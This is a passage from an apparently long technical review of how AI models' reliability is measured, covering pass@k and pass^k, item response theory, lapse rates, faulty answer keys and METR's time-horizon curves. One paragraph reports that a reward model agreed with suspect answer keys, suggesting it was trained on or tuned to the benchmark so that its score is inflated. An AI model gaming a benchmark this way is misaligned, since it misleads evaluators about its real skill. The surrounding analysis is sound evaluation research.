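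A flat ceiling for Astra is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's scores are about what one would expect if it had p = 0.71 on 4% of the items, always failed 2%, and always solved the rest. Raising p on the flaky items to 0.96 roughly reproduces the newer model's scores, and means that the odds of success rose about tenfold. If GPT-6 Astra actually had p = 0.02 on the items it seemed always to fail, and their odds also rose tenfold, the ceiling would rise by only about 0.9 points. That is less than the uncertainty in the change in pass@4, which is about 2 points either way, so the odds could still have risen by the same factor on every item.

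A paired test would be better than comparing separate intervals. Both versions answered the same 544 items, so an analyst can take the difference in their scores on each item and estimate how much the average difference would vary with another choice of families. Some of the uncertainty in each version's score comes from which items were in the test, and much of that cancels out if both versions tend to fail the same items. Results for each item would also show whether the 11 or so items that GPT-6.2 Astra always fails are the same ones that GPT-6 Astra failed.

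### More reasoning can raise the ceiling too

Kelly and colleagues conclude from family scores that more reasoning effort mainly raises the floor, but the ceiling on those scores was near 100% even at low effort. Scores on individual items leave more room for the ceiling to move, at least for weaker models.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, going from low to maximum effort raised family pass^4 from 35.3% to 67.6%, but raised family pass@4 by less than a point. On individual items, both measures rose substantially, pass@4 from 86.4% to 94.5% and pass^4 from 71.4% to 89.2%. This closed about 60% of both item-level gaps to 100%. The improvement looks broad and appears to include many items the model almost never solved at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 shows a similar pattern, with pass@4 rising from 81.2% to 89.4% and pass^4 from 53.9% to 76.3%.

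Other models gained little or nothing. Gemini 4 Neon generated about twelve times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its low one, but its family pass^4 went from 86.8% to 85.8%, a difference well within the noise.

The benefit of higher effort also depends heavily on the kind of task. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Averaged over all 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for tasks with strict constraints on the answer and 1.9 points for counting objects. Working longer lets a model check the steps of a procedure, but it apparently helps much less when the model has misread the picture.

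### The items were there because models failed them

All these numbers are open to the objection that Kelly and colleagues kept an item only if some model had failed it. They accept that the test measures reliability on tasks chosen to expose blind spots, and that the tasks are not a fair sample of everyday requests. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8% on the test, so it probably gets less than 2.2% of easy questions wrong in ordinary use.

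Many variants could have passed the filter without being a serious problem for any model. A variant needed just one failure in 28 runs to pass, and if all seven models had a 97% success rate on it, the chance of at least one failure would be 57%.

The paper's main reply is that 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting items, and that these models do about equally well on seeds and variants. The timing is a good argument because a later model's failures played no part in the original filter, so its score is not low merely because the team picked items on which that model had been unlucky. However, outputs from some of the tested models did inform the audit and the choice of which variant to drop. The timing also makes the comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and between the two Fable versions, reasonably fair. A comparison with GPT-5.5 would be biased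 against it, because it was used to help select the items.

The second point is weaker because seeds and variants were included only if they made a model fail, so similar scores on the two are no evidence about easy tasks in general.

Selection could also bias the ranking of companies. Three of the seven models in the filter came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the test covers more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's. That might explain part of OpenAI's lead, though nobody has measured how much.

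### Other tests of easy tasks

Models' scores on easy tasks depend a great deal on which tasks they get. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, with five items of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 categories. The same model averaged 84.5% on Kelly and colleagues' items.

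GPT-5.5 failed all 55 puzzles across 11 categories, which would be unlikely if it could usually solve them. Even its best performance on these puzzles was clearly poor, though newer models may do better. People found the puzzles at least as easy as the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a model's failure on an item that people find easy is not necessarily a lapse.

An earlier model, Claude Fable, already scored close to people on text questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick in the wording. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants.

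## Item response theory: what an ability score can and cannot show

To test whether a new model's worst performance has improved, researchers need to compare its results with an even gain across all items. Item response theory (IRT) gives that comparison a mathematical form. It is a family of statistical models, first developed for human exams, that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Researchers now use it to rank language models, shorten benchmarks and find faulty questions. IRT treats a failure on an easy item differently from a failure on a hard one, which seems useful for telling gains in worst performance from gains in best performance. But the standard versions assume that a gain reaches every item, and researchers mostly fit them to data with one run per item.

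### A table of models and items

An IRT analysis uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. In this small example, 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Models X and Y have the same total but miss different items. *Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006) describes an all-or-nothing theory from the 1930s and 1940s in which anyone who can answer a hard question can also answer every easier one on the same topic. Model Y breaks that rule because it missed item 3, which every other model solved, but solved item 4, which only one other model did. IRT gives each model a probability of success on each item, so Y's pattern is unlikely but possible.

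The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0. A model therefore has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty.

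The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, for each item: P = σ(a(θ − b)). A high a means that the probability of success rises steeply with ability around the item's difficulty, so the item separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. The three-parameter model adds a guessing level, c, the chance that a very weak model gets the item right: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). For a question with four options, c is often near 0.25.

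| Item | b | a | c | P when θ = 1 | P when θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Medium, more discriminating | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12% | 27% |
| Hard, with four options | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 34% | 45% |

In the Rasch model, a language model's total score holds all the information about its ability, so X and Y get the same θ. In the two-parameter model, their θ values can differ. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can differ in estimated ability if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. A two-parameter ability score therefore contains information that an average lacks, and that information depends on how well the analyst knows the items.

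### Estimating the numbers from a pool of models

An analyst cannot observe θ, a, b or c directly, and instead estimates them by finding the values that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. One common procedure updates the abilities with the item parameters held fixed, then updates the item parameters with the abilities held fixed, and repeats until the estimates converge.

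The ability scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the average ability in its pool of models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that pool's average, and the same model would get a lower ability score in a stronger pool.

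An analyst learns about an item from the models that attempted it. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found that the error in item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running one model repeatedly makes its results more precise but does not add another test-taker. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while studies of language models often have tens or hundreds.

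Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from so few models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their pool of up to 192 models into two random halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Difficulty estimates are more stable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the two-parameter model to 102 models' answers to the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the item rankings in different languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

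The results also depend on the choice of software. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The older estimation methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the pool of models was small or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Estimation can fail even with a large pool. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) had 2,211 models, and a standard package still failed to reach a solution on four of the six benchmarks they tried.

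Many models in a pool also share training data or descend from the same base model, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 unrelated test-takers would. Land and Bikel left out models whose answers closely matched another's, but still warn that their 114 models count for fewer than 114 independent ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities such methods extract from leaderboard scores are often proxies for model size. A scale that mostly separates large models from small ones may poorly measure the difference between two releases of similar size.

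### One ability moves every item

In the Rasch model, raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every item. *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, shows that the item's difficulty cancels out of the calculation. An evaluator testing whether a floor has risen needs this uniform gain in odds as a baseline. Given θ and the item difficulties, the evaluator can predict how far pass@4 and pass^4 should rise if only ability has changed.

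A single ability score, θ, cannot represent a gain in a language model's worst performance without a gain in its best. As Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, a language model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. The two-parameter model lets the odds of success grow faster with θ on some items than on others, but the item parameters alone fix those rates in advance.

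Real changes to a model don't always shift its results on every question in the same direction. When Faghih and colleagues switched on a reasoning mode, success became more frequent on some questions and less frequent on a somewhat larger number. A single θ can only go up or down, so this would appear as a small loss of ability. Likewise, θ would rise whether a developer had fixed careless slips or taught the model new mathematics, and the developer couldn't tell from θ which had happened. The evidence would be in how badly the fitted curve matched the new results, which person-fit statistics measure.

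### Two readings of a probability of 0.8

Suppose the fitted probability of success on an item is 0.8 for models of a given ability. This may mean that each of these models succeeds on 80% of its runs, or that 80% of the models succeed every time and the other 20% never do. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, calls these the "stochastic subject" and "random sampling" interpretations, respectively.

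*An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (Rasch, 1966) assumes that each encounter between one person and one item has its own probability of a correct answer. *Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968) allows the probability to be defined either over people or over people and repetitions.

For 100 models of equal ability, the two readings predict the following.

| | Each model succeeds on 80% of runs | 80% of models always succeed |
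|---|---|---|
| Models correct on one run | about 80 | about 80 |
| Models correct on both of two runs | about 64 | about 80 |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |

A table with one run per item contains only the first row. Any such table is equally probable under both readings, so testing more models or fitting a more elaborate curve cannot distinguish the two readings. Testing a single model on many items of equal difficulty cannot either, since one run of each does not show whether the model's successes are spread like model A's or model B's.

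Psychologists mostly could not resolve the ambiguity, because a person who sees a question twice may remember it. An evaluator can run a language model again in a fresh session, with no memory of the first attempt. The Stanford chapter emphasizes this advantage because it lets evaluators check an assumption that is untestable for human test-takers.

### Why repeated runs are not extra items

Most IRT models assume local independence, which means that once a language model's ability is known, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. This lets the analyst multiply the probabilities of the separate answers to get the probability of a whole row of answers. Entering six runs of the same 100 items as 600 items would break this assumption.

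Six runs of the same item fail this test. If a model always misreads a certain picture, one wrong answer predicts the other five, whatever the model's ability. An analysis that counts the six runs as separate items therefore understates the uncertainty in its estimates. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same result on an item, five of the six runs add no information, and the stated margin of error on its ability is too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The six runs also agree so strongly that the item may appear far more discriminating than it is.

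A better method records one count for each model and item, such as five correct out of six runs. Takayama and Shimizu's model accepts such counts. But counts alone don't show whether models of equal ability have the same chance of success on an item or differ consistently, because the formula still assumes that their chances are the same. If that chance is 0.8, the formula predicts that 26% of these models will be right on all six runs and almost none will be wrong on all six. If instead 80% of the models always succeed and the rest always fail, the figures will be 80% and 20%. More perfect and zero counts than the formula predicts are a sign that models of equal ability differ on the item in a stable way, and the analysis needs a term for those differences.

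### Letting models differ on particular items

The latent space item response model, which Jeon and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds such a term. It places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and uses the distance between them:

log odds of success = θ + β − distance

Here β is the item's easiness, the opposite of its difficulty. Two models with the same θ can now have different chances of answering the same item correctly, because one may be closer to that item on the map.

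Luo and colleagues fitted this model to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers, so the Rasch model would have given them nearly the same ability score. But OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives, and Smaug at logical deduction with three objects.

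Some of the differences had little to do with skill. One task has 250 yes-or-no questions about following directions, and the map separated all 145 whose correct answer is "No" from all 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". This suggests that models differ partly in how readily they answer "Yes" or "No". Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers. Leaving out this contribution moved two models with totals only 14 answers apart hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. A new release could gain or lose points in the same way if training changed its preference for "Yes".

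The map can show that a gain was concentrated in one region of a benchmark, which no single θ can do. It works by finding patterns that many models and items share, however, so an odd item that one model always fails may leave little trace. Its data also had only one scored answer for each model and item. For comparing two releases, a more direct approach would be to combine repeated runs with a separate adjustment, u, for each model and item:

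log odds of success = θ − b + u

An evaluator needs several runs to distinguish the adjustment u from luck, and can then estimate how large the adjustments usually are from the spread of the counts. If they are close to zero, most failures are chance failures that ability already predicts. Large adjustments mean that the model reliably passes or fails particular items, and the evaluator can check whether those items changed between releases.

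### A limit below 100%

All the curves so far approach 100% as ability rises, so a very able model should almost never fail an easy item. Barton and Lord proposed a four-parameter model in 1981 that drops this assumption:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The new parameter d, the upper asymptote, is the highest probability any test-taker can have of answering the item correctly. Pavlech and Martinková prove in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* that the four-parameter model is equivalent to a two-step process. First, the test-taker is either able or unable to solve the item. Then, someone who is able answers correctly with probability d and otherwise makes a mistake through inattention, while someone who is unable guesses correctly with probability c. Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter model, and setting c to 0 as well gives the two-parameter model.

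The parameter d belongs to the item, so it describes questions on which every strong model slips. A comparison between models needs a number that belongs to the model. The lapse rate, λ, is the chance that a model fails an item however easy the item is for it:

P = (1 − λ)σ(θ − b)

The two kinds of gain now have separate parameters. Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's items are easy, with b = −2, and 10% are hard, with b = 3. An old model has θ = 2 and λ = 0.05. One successor is more able, with θ = 3, and the other makes fewer careless errors, with λ = 0.01.

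| | Old model | More able successor | More careful successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| λ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Success on easy items | 93.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Success on hard items | 26% | 48% | 27% |
| Average score | 86.5% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| pass@4 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| pass^4 | 68.2% | 71.9% | 80.4% |
| θ from a Rasch model without lapses | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.75 |

The two successors have nearly the same average, but a user with hard problems would find one almost twice as good as the other. The last row shows the ability scores estimated with known difficulties but without λ. The careful successor gets the highest score of the three, although its ability has not changed. Most of the test items are easy, so making fewer slips on them greatly raises the ability estimate under the Rasch model.

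With enough items, one run of each successor can tell them apart. On a test of 1,000 items, the more able one would fail about 51 of the 900 easy items and solve about 48 of the 100 hard ones. The more careful one would fail about 25 of the easy items and solve about 27 of the hard ones. Both differences are roughly three times what chance would typically produce. On a test of 100 items, each difference shrinks to two or three answers, too few to distinguish from chance.

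Even a precise estimate of λ from single runs does not resolve Holland's ambiguity. A lapse rate of 0.05 may mean that the model has a 5% chance of slipping on every run of every easy item, or that it always fails a particular 5% of them. The pass@4 and pass^4 figures in the table assume that slips occur independently across runs. If the same items fail every time, the "careless" model has fixed blind spots. A model whose success rate falls gradually with difficulty will also fail some easy items without any lapses.

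Common IRT practice also makes λ harder to measure. An item gives the most information about θ when the model has an even chance of solving it. For a model with θ = 2, an item with b = −2 carries about a fourteenth as much information about ability as an item with b = 2. Shortened and adaptive tests therefore leave out items that are easy for the model, which are the items where lapses show up. Analysts also drop items that every model in the pool passes. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, usually the correct one. This makes sense for their purpose, but a lapse rate estimated from the remaining items would overstate the rate in ordinary use.

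We have little direct evidence yet on how much lapses matter when fitting language models' results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that adding a guessing parameter or an upper asymptote to the two-parameter model never improved it on one standard criterion for comparing statistical models. Those added limits belonged to items, so the finding does not rule out lapse rates that differ between language models.

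### When the answer key is wrong

A strong model may also be marked wrong on an easy item because the answer key is wrong. If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model will appear to have a lapse rate of 0.02 and will be marked wrong on the same items in every run. A weaker model may score better on those items, since it will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key.

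Land and Bikel used the upper asymptote, d, to look for such items. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, which included mathematics problems, science questions and tests that ask a model to choose the best of several replies. For each item that passed their filters, they fitted the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d at 0, the curve slopes downwards, which means that stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key. If the downward curve fits better, the key may be wrong.

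The downward curve fitted better for 874 items, about 5% of the total. GPT-5.4, weighing the judgments of several strong models, considered the answer keys wrong or debatable for 81% of these items, compared with 3% of the rest. Excluding debatable cases, 95% of the keys for the 200 most suspect items were wrong. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the reply marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The method flagged 32% of one set of chat comparisons but fewer than 1% of the grade-school mathematics problems. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were copied from older benchmarks.

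The method needs a fairly large pool of models. With half the models, precision on the 100 most suspect items hardly changed, at 97%, but it fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. A more basic problem is that the judge was itself a strong model, and the method looks for disagreement between strong models and the answer key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the pool barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but all strong models could share the same mistaken belief. If weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the curve slopes downwards even though the key is right. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as a list for people to review. The spatial reasoning item that 15 of 18 models failed in *Humanity's First Exam* needs the same review.

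A model's agreement with wrong answer keys can also suggest that its score is inflated. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to judge replies, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on the preference tests, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have been trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either would raise its score without improving its skill or care.

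Wrong answer keys explain only some of the failures on easy items. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong keys and ambiguous questions. The leading models of the time still failed some simple items, including elementary mathematics word problems, and some of the failures followed recognisable patterns. Cleaning a benchmark matters mainly for estimating a model's lapse rate. It matters less for measuring the change between two releases, because an item with a wrong key cancels out when both releases fail it.

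### Ability scores for safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, counting the response that each benchmark rewards as correct. They found that a single ability score can be misleading, because one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models' scores, while three explained 77%. The team named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

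Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model will answer harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations between ability on this benchmark and on two of the harmful-request benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77. An update that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind would therefore raise its success on some items and lower it on others. If an analyst used one "safety ability" for the whole collection, this change would appear as a gain or a loss depending on how many items of each kind the collection contained.

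The study collected one response per item, at temperature zero. This is enough to compare models' general tendencies, and about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the score on several of the benchmarks. But one response per item doesn't show how often a model would refuse the same request at the settings people actually use. An 80% refusal rate could mean that the model refuses a given harmful request on 80% of runs, in which case a person who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. It could also mean that the model always refuses 80% of the requests, in which case repeating one of those requests would never get an answer.

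## How steeply success falls as tasks get harder

A lapse rate describes failures unrelated to difficulty. Most failures do depend on difficulty, and two models can differ in how fast their success falls as items get harder. Psychologists call the graph of one test-taker's chance of success against item difficulty a person response curve. A steep curve means the test-taker nearly always succeeds up to some level of difficulty and nearly always fails beyond it. With a shallow curve, the test-taker occasionally fails items well below that level and sometimes succeeds on items well above it.

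Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

| Time the task takes a person | Model with a steep curve | Model with a shallow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.97% | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 33% |

The two-parameter item response model gives each item its own slope. In 1977 the psychologist James Lumsden proposed giving each person a slope too. He supposed that a person's ability wavers from one item to the next, and that more wavering makes that person's curve flatter. In 1983 Trabin and Weiss grouped test items by difficulty and compared each student's success in each group with the curve that item response theory predicted. Ferrando later developed models, many of them for personality questionnaires, that estimate how much each person wavers.

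If Lumsden's account held for language models, an evaluator could compare the slopes of two releases to see whether the newer one had become more dependable relative to its limit. The best-known data for this comparison come from METR, a research non-profit.

### Two points on one curve

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate when it has no reliable times. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

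METR then fits a curve for each model, with the formula given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

P = σ(β(ln h50 − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and β is the model's slope. This is a person response curve with the logarithm of t as the difficulty.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, h80. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the log odds are ln 4:

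ln 4 = β(ln h50 − ln h80)

h80 = h50 · exp(−ln 4/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when the slope is 0.6. Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of reliability.

If both horizons grow by the same factor between two releases, the slope has not changed. Doubling both, for example, multiplies the odds of success by 2^β on tasks of every length. A longer 80% horizon is therefore not evidence that a model's worst performance has improved more than its best. In METR's original data, which ran to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Toby Ord observes in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) that equal growth at every success rate stretches the whole curve sideways.

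### The 80% horizon falls behind

The gap between the two horizons has widened since then. The table gives METR's estimates for six models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed the pairs for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. The last two columns are calculated from the horizons.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | h80/h50 | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 1.0 |
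| o3 | original | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | original | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | original | 173 min | 32 min | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged | 320 min | 42 min | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged | 719 min | just over 60 min | about 0.09 | 0.6 |

On the original suite, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew less than twofold. This suggests that models' best performance was improving faster than their reliability.

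The sharpest contrast is between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR evaluated a month apart in late 2025. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was two thirds longer than Codex-Max's, but its 80% horizon was about a sixth shorter. Their fitted curves cross at tasks of about 50 minutes. The predicted success rates are 95% for Codex-Max and 92% for Opus 4.5 on five-minute tasks, and 30% and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

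The evidence for this difference is weak. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon at 81 to 411 minutes for Codex-Max and 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5. Both models attempted the same tasks, so some of that uncertainty cancels in a comparison, but few of those tasks were near the limits of what the models can do. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that take a person between one and four hours.

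When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose by 11% and its estimate of the 80% horizon rose by more than half, although the model had not changed. About a month later, METR corrected an error that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Only the Opus 4.6 row above includes that correction.

The newest models are near the limit of what the suite can measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR warns that the suite's estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) used new, harder tasks and found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

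### Constant and declining hazard

Ord's 2025 essay offers a reason for success to fall with task length at all. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the whole. If every minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the model has a constant hazard rate, and its success halves with each additional h50 of task length:

P = 2^(−t/h50)

If success falls exponentially with task length, a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. The exponential curve has no separate slope parameter, so a model can become more dependable at a given task length only by lengthening its horizon. Ord found that this curve fitted six of METR's models about as well as the logistic curve did, with one fitted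 parameter per model instead of two.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the same idea on 50 computational mathematics problems. They measured human time from the five fastest solvers of each problem and binned the problems by that time. The exponential curve fitted the bins fairly well, with a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 model configurations that had attempted the most problems. But binning averages away differences between problems that take people equally long, and those differences matter a great deal for interpreting the curve.

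Ord dropped the constant hazard rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

P = 2^(−(t/h50)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and declines over the course of a task when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a typical value of about 0.6, with little change as models improved. For METR's human testers, k was about 0.37.

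The choice of curve matters most for short tasks. The table compares four curves that all have a 50% horizon of two hours. The logistic curve's slope of 0.83 makes it as steep at two hours as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 1-minute task | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 min | 1 min 44 s | 99.4% | 6% |
| Declining hazard, k = 0.6 | 18 min | 6 s | 96.2% | 20% |
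| Declining hazard, k = 0.37 | 6 min | under 1 s | 88.9% | 31% |
| Logistic | 23 min | 28 s | 98.2% | 24% |

With k = 0.6, the model fails one-minute tasks more than six times as often as a constant hazard would predict, but fails long ones less often than predicted. The logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about five in this example. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, and METR does not publish them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

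METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded but not when it failed, so they can't directly show whether the hazard declines, meaning that an agent gets safer the longer it works. Even if the hazard were constant within every task, some tasks would be riskier per minute than others of the same length. Average success across these tasks would then fall more slowly with length than a single exponential curve, which would look like a declining hazard. Ord made the same point in 2025 about the human curve, which pools people of different skill. A low k, like a shallow slope, may therefore reflect the mix of tasks or people rather than any single task or person.

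### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Lumsden's account requires the horizontal axis to measure difficulty for the test-taker. METR's axis measures how long a task takes a person, and among tasks that take people equally long, some are much harder for language models than others. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted an item response model that gives each task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

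That spread alone could produce the slopes METR reports. A model that solved every task below a certain difficulty and none above it would get identical results in every run. Its success rate would still decline gradually as tasks took humans longer, because tasks of each length would lie on both sides of its limit. If the spread follows a bell curve as wide as Moss estimated, this model's 80% horizon would be 0.27 times its 50% horizon, close to the ratio of 0.25 measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

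Repeated runs confirm that much of the slope comes from differences between tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have given the same result on only about 3% of them. So rerunning GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours should make a difference on only about a third of them.

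*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. If a model's success depended only on chance and how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the model–task pairs would have the same result in every run, but 83% did.

The 80% horizon also depends on how an analyst handles variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Moss distinguishes a "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a "marginal" one, for a random task of that length. The two agree at 50% success but differ greatly at 80%, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5, a METR researcher read Moss's results as about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one, compared with METR's own estimate of 42 minutes. The marginal figure is the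 relevant one for someone who gives the model a random task. But it includes tasks that the model would fail on every attempt, so it does not measure how much the model's results vary between attempts at the same task.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though METR considers anything from no change to a 50% increase possible. These errors affect the growth trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

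### A few failures on easy tasks

Lapses can also make a capable model's curve shallow. METR's logistic curve has no lapse rate, so failures on very short tasks affect the fitted slope instead. With a slope of 1, the curve predicts that a model with a one-hour horizon fails one in 61 one-minute tasks, and that a model with a 12-hour horizon fails one in 721. If both models actually fail one in 100, the second fails about seven times as many as its curve predicts, and the fitting procedure flattens the curve. A newer model can therefore have a shallower slope than its predecessor just because its ability rose and its lapse rate stayed the same.

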